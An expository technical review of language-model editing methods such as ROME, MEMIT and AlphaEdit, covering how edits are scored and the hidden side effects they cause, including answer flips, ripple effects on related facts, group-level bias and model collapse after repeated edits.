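# Detecting hidden behavioral side effects of repeated model editing

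## How models are edited, and how edits are scored

Model editing changes a chosen answer of a trained language model by altering a small part of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what text the model produces. Researchers developed it because facts go out of date one at a time, and retraining a large model is expensive. The same weights also affect the model's other answers, so an edit can change behavior that nobody meant to change, and later edits can add to the effect. Developers of editing methods usually check whether the model gives the new answer, whether its answers about related facts are unchanged, and whether it still does well on general exams. A model can pass those checks and still differ from the original in how confident it is or which requests it refuses. Most experiments on the problem use open-weight models (anyone can download the weights) of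 about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so their results may not apply to the largest systems.

### Facts as keys and values

Researchers who edit models represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of Michael Jordan (subject), who plays the sport of (relation) basketball (object). An edit keeps the subject and relation but changes the object, for example from basketball to baseball. Test edits are often deliberately false, because the unedited model is unlikely to produce false statements already.

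Editing a fact requires some idea of where the model stores it. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 true statements, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name. The noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one internal state at a time to its noise-free value. Restoring a single middle-layer state at the last token of the name recovered up to 8.7 points, and the feed-forward blocks accounted for most of that recovery.

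Based on this evidence, they treated the second weight matrix of a feed-forward block, W, as a lookup table. The input vector k (the key) encodes the subject, and the output vector v = Wk (the value) encodes the information the model retrieves about that subject. Editing a fact then means changing W so that it returns a new value for an existing key.

### Four ways to write a new answer

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, handles one fact at a time. The key k\* is an average of the vectors that "Michael Jordan" produces after 50 short random openings. An optimizer then searches for a value v\* that makes "baseball" likely, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Michael Jordan is a". The new matrix follows in one step:

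$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here C is the uncentered covariance of keys, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the scalar k\*ᵀC⁻¹k. ROME limits the disturbance to other facts because C⁻¹ gives little weight to directions that ordinary text uses heavily. Simplified accounts omit C. For example, Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, print the update without it and conclude that ROME has no explicit mechanism for preserving other facts. The original formula does have one, but it protects typical keys on average and does not guarantee that any particular fact is preserved.

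MEMIT extends the idea to thousands of facts at once. Stack the new keys in a matrix K₁, and let R be the gap between the values wanted for them and the values W now returns. The change to the matrix is

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

where C₀ is the key covariance again, multiplied by a constant (typically 15,000) that sets how much old associations count against new ones. This is a least-squares compromise, so no single new fact has to come out exactly. MEMIT also spreads the work over several layers. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it changes layers 3 to 8: the first takes a sixth of the gap, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on, with the keys computed afresh each time because a change in one layer alters what the later ones receive.

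AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaces the compromise with a restriction. The method collects keys K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, finds the directions that those keys do not use, and builds a matrix P that projects any change onto them. Since PK₀ = 0, the edited matrix W + ΔP returns the same values for the preserved keys as before. With K_p for the keys of earlier edits, which the method also tries to leave alone, the full update is

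$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R K_1^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I)^{-1}$$

In real models almost no direction is strictly unused. Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if its eigenvalue, a measure of how much the keys use it, is below 0.01, so the protection is approximate. It may also be narrow, since *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports fewer than 20 protected dimensions in a space of more than 10,000.

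*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit as cases of a single objective, with one weight on getting the new facts right and another on keeping the old ones. ROME results when the weight on new facts grows without limit, AlphaEdit results when the weight on old facts does, and MEMIT falls between them.

Fine-tuning edits a model by training it further on the new answer until that answer becomes likely. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* for adapting models to whole tasks, is a version that uses fewer resources. The original matrix W₀ stays fixed while training adjusts two thin matrices B and A, and the model computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, and r can be as small as one or two even when d is 12,288. B starts at zero, so training begins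 from the unedited model. After training, an engineer can merge BA into the weights and later subtract it. The small rank restricts the form of the change but does not prevent it from affecting other facts. Editing studies often include a variant called AdaLoRA, which *LOKI* (2026) describes as training on the new answer alone. Older comparisons may be unfair to fine-tuning methods. According to *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025), editing researchers had changed fine-tuning to handle requests one at a time, which is not how models are normally trained.

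### Removal

Removal, which most papers call unlearning, is meant to stop a model from showing a piece of knowledge or a behavior. Unlike an edit, a removal request doesn't come with a new object, so somebody has to decide what the model should produce instead. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) tries three substitutes within ordinary editing methods: a dummy answer, an incorrect one and an avoidant one. For Jordan, these might be a placeholder word, "soccer" and "I'm not sure". ROME sometimes made the model output gibberish when the target was an incorrect or avoidant answer.

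Other removal methods rely on training. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, so the model gets worse at predicting it. Gradient difference combines this with normal training on material worth keeping, and preference optimization trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know". All three methods change weights that the model also uses for other answers, so removal raises the same worry about side effects as editing.

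### One edit, or one after another

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, define sequential editing by the rule

$$M_t = E(M_{t-1}, S_t)$$

M₀ is the unedited model, S_t is the set of edits made at step t (no edit appears in two sets), and E is the editing method. Each step edits the model produced by the previous step. But researchers have usually tested editing methods by making an edit, scoring the model, and restoring the original weights before making the next edit. Each test therefore scores E(M₀, S_t), and damage cannot build up across edits.

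The number of weight updates depends on batch size as well as the number of edits, because S_t may hold one fact or many. Suresh and Hariharan's standard run makes 2,000 edits in batches of 100, which is 20 updates. An experimenter can also make all the edits in one joint batch. A claim that a method "handles 10,000 edits" means little without saying how the edits were batched, because batching can greatly change the result. Liu and colleagues report that on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after 2,000 sequential edits, whereas a joint batch still worked at 10,000.

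### The standard scores

The Jordan edit can serve for all the usual tests.

| Score | Example question after the edit | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success | "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" | "baseball" is more probable than "basketball" |
| Paraphrase score | "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" | the same, in new wording |
| Locality | "What sport does Kobe Bryant play?" | "basketball" is still more probable than "baseball" |
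| Benchmark utility | general exam questions, for example from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test | average accuracy stays close to the unedited model's |

The first three are percentages calculated over all the edits in a run. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J on CounterFact, a collection of false facts made for testing edits, Meng and colleagues measured 98.9% edit success, a paraphrase score of 88.6% and locality of 73.7%. The unedited model's locality was only 83.5% because it already got some neighbors wrong. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three, which is what choosing randomly between the two objects would score.

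Locality scores depend heavily on which control questions the tester picks. In the question-answering set zsRE, the control question is an unrelated fact drawn at random. GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% on it before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after editing with each of seven methods, including plain fine-tuning. On CounterFact, whose control questions concern closely related subjects, the same fine-tuning method cut locality from 78.1% to 40.4%. Meng and colleagues, who ran both tests, concluded that the zsRE score is not a sensitive measure of damage.

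Some papers add a fluency score, which measures how varied the word sequences in the output are, because a model can pass the edit test with useless output such as "baseball baseball baseball". The score detects gross failures, as in the MEMIT experiments, where fine-tuning reached 99.4% edit success while the fluency score fell from 622 to 294. However, it misses smaller ones. ROME and a constrained form of fine-tuning had nearly equal fluency scores on GPT-2 XL (621.9 and 621.4), yet 15 volunteers who compared the texts tended to find ROME's less fluent.

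### Flips: changes that an average conceals

Benchmark utility can hide changes in a model's behavior because gains and losses cancel. Suppose a model answers 620 of 1,000 questions correctly. After editing, it gets 50 of those wrong and correctly answers 50 that it used to get wrong. Its accuracy is still 62%, but its flip rate, the share of questions that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, is 10%.

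In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) briefly trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with ordinary fine-tuning, then tested it on four unrelated tasks. On average, 3.56% of the items went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by only 0.05 points even though about 7% of the outcomes had flipped.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced flips as a measure for compressed language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They studied quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original model's, while flips reached 13.6%. Their count excludes answers that change from one wrong option to another; including those would raise the MMLU figure by 43%.

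Dutta and colleagues traced the balance between losses and gains to the margin between a model's best and second-best options. Margins are wide where the model is right and narrow where it is wrong, so a small disturbance changes a larger share of the wrong answers. This offsets the fact that a disturbed answer has several ways to become wrong and only one way to become right. In a 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, 5.0% of the correct MMLU answers changed and 13.2% of the incorrect ones did, and a third or more of the changed wrong answers can be expected to become correct. Narrow margins should make answers fragile under any small change to the weights, including an edit, although an edit is not random noise.

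The idea of counting flips is older than its use on compressed models. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined a "negative flip" as an item that an old classifier got right and its replacement gets wrong, and *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips in language-model updates such as the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models with their originals. It counted a flip wherever the most probable token changed, which requires no answer key. The share of positions that flipped was almost equal to the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are (median ratio 1.05). *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) treats disagreement between two compressed copies on a question as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

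A raw flip count can overstate the change, for two reasons. One is guessing. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, subtract the right-to-wrong flips that luck alone would produce, which they estimate as

$$\frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a')$$

where a and a′ are the accuracies before and after and k is the number of options. For the 1,000 questions above, with four options each, this comes to 0.38/3 × 0.38, or about 48 questions, and the figure for wrong-to-right flips is the same. Nearly all of the 100 flips would then be luck. But the correction assumes that guesses before and after are independent. That is reasonable when the software samples each answer at random, as in Harmon and colleagues' tests. It is much too strict when a model always gives its most probable answer, because an unchanged model then repeats its guesses.

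Changing the software that runs a model, restarting it, or grouping the questions differently can also flip answers, even when the weights are unchanged. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips beyond this background level. Anyone comparing an edited model with its original should therefore run the original twice.

### What "hidden" means, and which models it concerns

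From here on, a "hidden" side effect is one that edit success, locality and benchmark utility do not detect. The term does not imply that the model is concealing anything. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a single edit changed a model's answer to whether the basketball player Klay Thompson had ever changed teams. The edit scored a perfect 1.0 on both edit success and locality. Before the edit, the model had correctly said that Thompson's teammate Steph Curry had played for only one team. When asked again afterward, it said Curry had won a championship with the Toronto Raptors.

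It is less clear how much companies edit the models people use. Harmon and colleagues describe practitioners repeatedly training models further, often on amounts of data comparable to early pretraining. That makes retraining the main way of changing a model, though some developers may also patch single facts. Meng and colleagues offered ROME as a tool for studying where models store knowledge, and wrote that it is "not intended as a practical method for large-scale model training". Damage from thousands of edits is also a poor guide to damage from retraining, since Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting across almost 30 combinations of model and training method. The same comparison can still be used for retraining, with the same questions put to the model before and after and the answers matched item by item.

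## What else changes when one fact is edited

Facts depend on one another. When Lionel Messi moved to Inter Miami, his league and country of residence also changed, but his date of birth did not. A model edited to give his new team should follow the same pattern in its other answers about him. The usual scores give little information about this, because edit success covers only his team, and locality, as CounterFact measures it, covers other people's teams.

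In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built RippleEdits, a collection of edits and questions that was the first systematic test of such consequences. They define an edit's ripple effect as the set of other facts that a model must add, change or delete to stay consistent, and its severity as the number of those facts. Moving Rome to France is a severe edit because it also changes the Colosseum's country and the city's language, while giving the musician Prince another sibling is a mild one.

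### Six questions about one edit

Suppose an edit adds Nicholas Carminowe to Prince's siblings. The six criteria in RippleEdits then correspond to these questions:

| Criterion | Example question | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Yes: Prince, since siblinghood runs both ways |
| Composition I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Yes: Carminowe's profession now counts |
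| Composition II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes: Prince founded it, so Carminowe is one |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes: this is the same person |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | No: still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

Composition I goes from the new object to another fact about him, while Composition II starts elsewhere and leads to Prince. To separate relation specificity from logical generalization, Cohen and colleagues wrote rules by hand for 54 relations, listing which other relations depend on each one. Changing someone's mother, for example, affects their siblings, aunts and uncles. All the questions are within two links of the edited fact.

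The paper's abstract lists 5,000 edits, but the counts in its data description add up to 4,000. Half are true facts that had recently entered Wikidata, a public database. The other half are false, with 1,000 about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. Each edit has an average of about 19 to 27 questions. On average, less than one question per edit tests preservation, so the preservation scores are based on little data.

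### Most consequences did not follow

Cohen and colleagues edited one fact at a time in four models, ranging from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. They used ROME, MEMIT and MEND. MEND trains a second network to turn fine-tuning gradients into small weight changes. They counted only edits that had succeeded, and only questions whose original answer the model knew before the edit.

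Average accuracy over the criteria was between 38% and 66%. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting. Accuracy on logical generalization was much lower and depended on the subject. ROME in GPT-J reached 53.8% on randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% on popular ones.

The relation-specificity scores matter more for side effects, because they measure how often the model still correctly answers questions about the same subject whose answers the edit should not change. In GPT-2 XL they averaged 34.4% for MEND, 37.6% for ROME and 39.1% for MEMIT. The model had answered all of these questions correctly beforehand, so after a single successful edit it failed roughly six in ten of them. The failures were mostly new errors. In samples of 200 failures per setting, the model repeated its old answer at most 32% of the time. Otherwise it gave a wrong or unrelated answer, or avoided answering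 with phrases such as "a mystery".

Cohen and colleagues got the best results without changing the weights. They put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and then asked the question. This method scored more than 10 points higher than ROME in GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The comparison is slightly loose because they tested each method only on the edits that had succeeded with it. Still, the 29-point gap suggests that LLaMA could work out many of the consequences when the fact was in the prompt, and that writing the fact into the weights did not make it available for the same reasoning.

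Newer models still have this problem. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B on the popular part of RippleEdits, undoing each edit before making the next. With four standard methods, logical generalization was between 16.5% and 23.7%. They then used logical rules to derive the facts implied by each edit, and edited those too. With MEMIT on Llama 3, this raised logical generalization from 18.6% to 58.7% but lowered edit success from 99.8% to 90.0%.

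Dong and colleagues also found reasons to distrust part of the score. A question may depend on a linking fact that the model has wrong. If an edit changes which university someone graduated from, and the model has the wrong location for that university, it will name the wrong city even if its reasoning is sound. Some edits also have no single correct consequence. Siblings normally share a father, so if A gains a sibling B, either A's father becomes B's or B's father becomes A's, and the edit does not settle which. An answer that fails to change is therefore weaker evidence of damage than a change in an answer that should have stayed the same, such as a person's mother tongue after an edit that adds a sibling.

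### Damage concentrates on the edited subject

ROME uses the subject as the key, which is a reason to expect that editing one fact about a subject will affect others. The key for "Michael Jordan" is much the same whether the question concerns his sport or his birthplace, so an edit to either fact changes what the model retrieves for both questions.

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, tested this in models whose entire knowledge they controlled. They invented 200 entities and 50 relations and built two networks of facts from them. In one, all links were equally likely. In the other, as in real knowledge, a few entities had many links and many had few. They trained small GPT-2-style models with 6, 12 or 24 layers until each reproduced about 99% of the facts, and then edited facts with ROME.

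After an edit, the models still gave the original answer for at least 99% of the facts that shared the edited relation but had a different subject, compared with between 17% and 57% of the facts that shared the subject. CounterFact's locality questions also keep the relation and change the subject, so if real models behave similarly, the standard test measures side effects where ROME does the least harm.

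The usual locality test can hide further side effects because it checks only whether the model ranks the original answer above the edit's new object. After the Jordan edit, a question about his birthplace would pass if the model ranked "Brooklyn" above "baseball", even if it now answered "Chicago". In the 12-layer model trained on the more realistic network, 82% of same-subject facts passed this test, but only 25% kept their original answer.

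Takahashi and colleagues then looked for facts that are risky to edit. In the realistic network, editing a subject with more links tended to reduce accuracy more, with a strong correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 depending on the model. This is partly because a subject with more facts has more that an edit can damage. In the evenly linked network, where entities differ less, the correlation was only 0.26 to 0.33. In five of the six models, edits that moved the subject's internal representation further also tended to do more damage.

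Facts were more likely to change if their relation resembled the edited one. Takahashi and colleagues report the same for facts whose objects lie in crowded regions of the model's internal space, but the differences are small and, in one model, reversed. Their third factor, "distortion", is the distance a fact's representation moved divided by the distance the subject's representation moved. Calculating it requires the edited model, so it can't be used to identify vulnerable facts before an edit. It is also unsurprising that facts whose representations moved further changed more often.

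These results all come from one editing method and from toy models in which every name is a single token. But the low relation-specificity scores in RippleEdits suggest the same pattern in ordinary models.

### Two rates instead of one

An average over all six criteria mixes two different failures, since a model can fail to change an answer or fail to keep one. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, score the two separately. For an edit e, let C_c be the facts that should change and C_s the facts that should not, and let f and f⁺ be the model before and after. Then

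$$\mathrm{PRR}(e)=\frac{1}{|C_c|}\sum_{i\in C_c}\mathbf{1}[f^+(s_i,r_i)=o_i^*]$$

$$\mathrm{NRR}(e)=\frac{1}{|C_s|}\sum_{j\in C_s}\mathbf{1}[f(s_j,r_j)=o_j \ \text{and}\ f^+(s_j,r_j)\neq o_j]$$

The positive ripple rate (PRR) is the share of dependent facts for which the edited model gives the new answer. The negative ripple rate (NRR) is the share of facts the edit should have left alone that the model had right before the edit and wrong after it. The NRR denominator includes facts the model already had wrong before the edit, so the rate understates the loss among those it had right.

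Huang and colleagues edited GPT-J with five methods, applying one request from the RippleEdits benchmark at a time. The methods included PMET, which is related to MEMIT, and GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts.

| Method | Should change, and did (PRR) | Should stay, but went wrong (NRR) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
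| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |
| Average | 62.5% | 64.7% |

AlphaEdit did the most damage to facts that should have stayed the same, despite its protected keys. The protection can't fully cover the edited subject's key, because the edit has to change what that key retrieves. AlphaEdit also had the second-best rate of wanted changes, so a single average would have partly hidden the damage.

These rates depend heavily on which questions are asked. Dong and colleagues' figure of about 20% for logical generalization and Huang and colleagues' 62.5% for wanted changes are both based on RippleEdits, but Huang and colleagues assembled their own sets of dependent and independent facts. They checked 200 of these sets and found that 92.5% were free of errors and contradictions.

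The unwanted changes were more common where the facts to be preserved had keys close to the edit's key or to one another. The paper reports this as a correlation and uses it to design an editing method that plans the changes to related facts together. The method was tested on 839 edits in successive batches of 10, one of the few ripple tests in which edits accumulate. In Llama 3 8B, it reached 72.4% on relation specificity, against 58.7% for the best earlier method. Edit success was 96.2% instead of 99.2%, partly because the method skips edits that look unsafe.

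### Facts that are close only inside the model

RippleEdits tests facts linked to the edited fact in ways a person would recognize, but a model can also represent two facts similarly when they have no such link. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) looked for damage to such facts in a set of 30,319. For each edit, they selected the facts whose internal representations were most similar to that of the edited fact, regardless of topic, and measured how much the model's perplexity on them changed. They report that even the best existing method severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts.

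Their detailed results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that edits preferentially affect facts with similar representations. A single ROME edit changed average perplexity very little. After 50 ROME edits to scattered facts, the average change was 981 for facts one step from an edit in their network of similar facts, 1,002 for facts two steps away, and 995 for facts with no connection to any edit. By then similarity made no difference, so the damage looks general. With MEMIT, the average change stayed between about −4 and 4 even after 200 edits. An average that close to zero doesn't rule out serious damage to a minority of facts, just as steady accuracy doesn't rule out flips.

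### Whether the new answer is new knowledge

The tests so far are based on the assumption that an edit scored as successful has worked. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*. They made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 with nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. One edit changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. They then prompted the edited model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" and checked whether it still continued with "English".

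On CounterFact, the edited Llama 3 gave the new answer to the ordinary question in 96% to 98% of cases, but it also gave that answer to the negated question in 67% to 77%. Edits that used a negated statement had a similar problem. When the researchers edited with "is not English" and then asked what the language is, the model answered with the word the edit was meant to rule out in 76% to 86% of cases.

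How these methods work helps explain the result. A GPT-style model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" comes next. The edit acts on that state, so it pushes the model toward "English" in both cases, and only later processing can adjust for the "not".

Later processing sometimes keeps an edited model from giving the answer that a negated question excludes. On another collection, Wiki-Counterfact, Llama 3 gave the excluded answer to only 4% to 8% of the negated questions, which does not fit the paper's claim that every method collapses on all four collections. The results also lack a control figure for how often the unedited models complete a negated sentence with a fact they learned in ordinary training, so some of the failure may be a general weakness with negation.

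A second test avoids negation by asking the model to judge whether a complete statement, such as that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, is true or false. Qwen2.5 had produced the new CounterFact answers in 65% to 94% of cases, depending on the method, but called the matching statements true in only 27% to 37%. Llama 3 had produced the new answers in 96% to 98% of cases and called the matching statements true in 46% to 77%. These percentages exclude statements that the model accepted both before and after the edit, so they come from the harder cases.

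Liu, Xu and colleagues attribute both results to shortcuts like those that adversarial attacks exploit, though this is still a hypothesis. In such attacks, a tiny, meaningless change to an image makes a classifier give the wrong label. The measurements do show that a high edit-success score can reflect little more than a strong association between a name and a word. The researchers tested after 2,000 edits, so it is unclear how much of the weakness is present after the first.

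### Locality for different groups of people

Even a well-chosen locality score is an average, so it can stay steady while the answers about one group of people get worse. To look for this, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, built SeeSaw-CF, a collection of 3,516 edits to facts about a person's field of work, native language, citizenship, gender or place of birth.

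After an edit that changes the mathematician Thomas Joannes Stieltjes's native language from Dutch to English, one set of probes tests the model on other people who really are native English speakers, such as Barack Obama. The researchers measure how much more probable the right answer is than the alternative before and after the edit, then average the change by race, geographic origin and gender.

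With MEMIT, the most affected of five models was Mistral-instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Each case combined a group with a property, such as East Asian people and citizenship. The model's confidence in the right answer fell in 9 of 35 cases by geographic origin (25.7%), 10 of 30 by race (33%) and 3 of 8 by gender (37.5%). Most of the falls were smaller than one percentage point. All three by gender concerned men, and two of the ten by race concerned white people, so the falls were not limited to minorities.

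An overall score doesn't show how an edit's effects differ between groups. The clearest example comes from GPT-J, an older model. When Halevy and colleagues used MEND to edit citizenship in it, the right answer's lead shrank by 22 points for East Asian people, 10 for Black people and 3 for white people, but grew by 3 for Jewish people.

Other probes test a different property of the edited person. GPT-J's accuracy on people's field of work fell from 24% to 7% after MEMIT edited their gender. Halevy and colleagues interpret such drops as a sign that the model ties occupation to gender and nationality. It may well do so, but editing a birthplace also cut accuracy on field of work, from 22% to 12%. Much of the drop could therefore be the damage that edits ordinarily do to other facts about the same subject, which Takahashi and colleagues measured.

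Free-form text gave stronger evidence of bias. Three annotators compared 252 pairs of short biographies that GPT-J wrote before and after MEMIT edits, scoring each flaw from −1 (worse before) to 1 (worse after). The average score was 0.51 for sexism with gender edits and 0.17 for xenophobia with citizenship edits. After one edit, GPT-J described the physicist Arthur Schawlow as "a female cat". Most gender edits went from male to female, and most citizenship edits went from a European country to an Asian, Middle Eastern or African one, so we can't tell from this experiment what the opposite edits would do.

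Halevy and colleagues do not say clearly whether they applied the edits one at a time or in batches. They report a running time of about five minutes per 900 edits, which suggests batches but does not confirm it. This matters because a small fall in the model's confidence about unrelated people means something different after one edit than after 900.

### Facts only, and mostly one edit

The same uncertainty affects the wider literature. Cohen and colleagues, Dong and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues, who compared five methods, all scored models after single edits. Wang and colleagues went up to 200 edits. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) argues that the relation between the number of edits and a model's performance needs more systematic study. It compares editing methods over a wide range of batch sizes and also runs general language tests.

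Apart from the biographies in SeeSaw-CF, nearly all of these tests compare a model's answers about facts with a key written in advance. Making more edits would not remove this second limit. An edited model could pass every test and still have become more confident in its errors or more likely to help with a dangerous request.

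## Collapse after one edit and after thousands

One bad edit, or a long enough run of ordinary ones, can make a model lose its general ability to produce sensible text or answers. Researchers call this collapse. The usual editing scores can miss even damage this broad. Collapse also makes subtler changes harder to detect, because a broken model gives misleading results on tests of refusal, honesty and most other behavior.

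### One edit that destroys a model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used ROME to teach GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. The edited model wrote meaningless text, and its scores on three general tests fell nearly to chance.

To find out how common this was, they needed a check cheap enough to repeat after tens of thousands of separate edits, and they chose perplexity. For a text of n tokens, it is

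$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

A model with a perplexity of 37 predicts each token about as well as if it were choosing evenly among 37 candidates. Yang and colleagues measured perplexity on 50 sentences from sources such as books and Wikipedia, and counted anything above 1,000 as collapse.

The researchers tested four editing methods on three models, applying each edit separately to the unedited model. On CounterFact, single ROME edits collapsed GPT-2 XL in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in 21. The worst Llama 2 edit raised perplexity from 37 to 7,751, while a randomly chosen stable edit left it at 37. In the collapsed model, accuracy fell from 78% to 51% on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, and from 68% to 0.1% on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage.

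The collapsed model's weights had changed much more than the stable one's, so the update was too large. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, most harmful edits had a common one-word subject at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft" or "Canada". In Llama 2, the subjects were usually names ending in a period, such as "Joe Garagiola Sr."

*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* cites later work that traced ROME's failures to its use of two different key vectors for one subject. That would fit the collapse seen after a single edit. ROME averages one key over random openings placed before the subject. When the subject begins the prompt, the other key is computed without an opening and can be very different. The denominator in ROME's formula can then become small, which makes the update large. If this is the whole explanation, single-edit collapse is a fixable flaw in ROME rather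 than a general property of editing.

The standard scores were poor indicators of harmful edits. One harmful edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of the product Motion from Apple to Microsoft. It had a perfect locality score of 1, although perplexity rose from 68 to 6,275 and PIQA accuracy was 55%. Another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, had a locality score of 0 but left perplexity and PIQA accuracy almost unchanged. The two edited models also had similar fluency scores, 612 and 643. Averaging scores over thousands of edits makes such cases even harder to detect.

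### Perplexity as a cheap alarm

Yang and colleagues prepared 23 damaged versions of each model, with perplexities from near normal to about 50,000, and ran general tests on all of them. Scores fell as perplexity rose, and the number of sentences used to measure perplexity made little difference to the correlation. An engineer could therefore run a small perplexity check after every edit and run compute-heavy benchmarks only when the result looks suspicious.

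A threshold of 1,000 is too high for anything short of ruin, however. This is clear from the results for Llama 2 after 107 ordinary CounterFact edits in sequence:

| Method | Perplexity | PIQA | LAMBADA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37 | 78.5% | 68.1% | 18.6% |
| ROME | 38 | 78.0% | 67.3% | 17.3% |
| MEMIT | 100 | 70.7% | 49.2% | 1.2% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 2,170 | 57.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
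| MEND | 44,600 | 51.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the MEMIT row, perplexity was a tenth of the threshold, yet the model had lost nearly all its ability to answer Natural Questions, a set of factual questions without answer options. This result does not support Yang and colleagues' claim that both ROME and MEMIT preserved the model's abilities. A rise in perplexity relative to the unedited model is a better warning sign than a fixed limit. But perplexity on ordinary sentences is unlikely to reveal a change in which requests a model refuses. Yang and colleagues recommend perplexity only for detecting drastic change.

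When the 107 edits that had each caused a collapse on their own were applied in sequence, nearly every combination of method and model collapsed within 60 edits. ROME raised Llama 2's perplexity to about 10¹¹. Giving every token in the vocabulary equal probability would produce a perplexity of about 32,000, so the edited model was confidently predicting wrong tokens.

MEMIT seemed to do little damage to GPT-2 XL, where perplexity ended at 73, but only 23 of the 107 edits had worked. A method that barely changes a model will also barely damage it, so the absence of collapse means little without the edit-success score. HardEdit is a set of 469 difficult edits that the team wrote with GPT-3.5, keeping only those that made GPT-2 XL collapse when applied with ROME. The set is useful for testing worst cases, but it can't show how often ordinary edits cause collapse.

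### Dozens of ordinary edits

Li and colleagues tested longer sequences of CounterFact edits, mostly made one at a time. The unedited Llama 2 scored 45.9% on MMLU. With ROME, the score was 44.2% after 20 edits, 27.0% after 50 and 0.1% after 100. With MEMIT, it was still 44.3% after 100 edits but zero after 500. With KN, which alters individual neurons, it fell to zero within 10 edits. Scores can fall below the 25% expected from guessing because the model had to write out its answer, and a broken model doesn't produce a valid one.

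One arithmetic question shows the stages of decline. A program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer in the third than in the second. The unedited model correctly gave a total of 366. After 50 MEMIT edits it gave 306, and after 100 it gave 126, both times in fluent, plausible steps. After 10 KN edits it repeated "in the English in the English" in a loop. When Li and colleagues extended ROME, MEMIT and PMET to 10,000 edits, the models output an empty string or random characters for every input.

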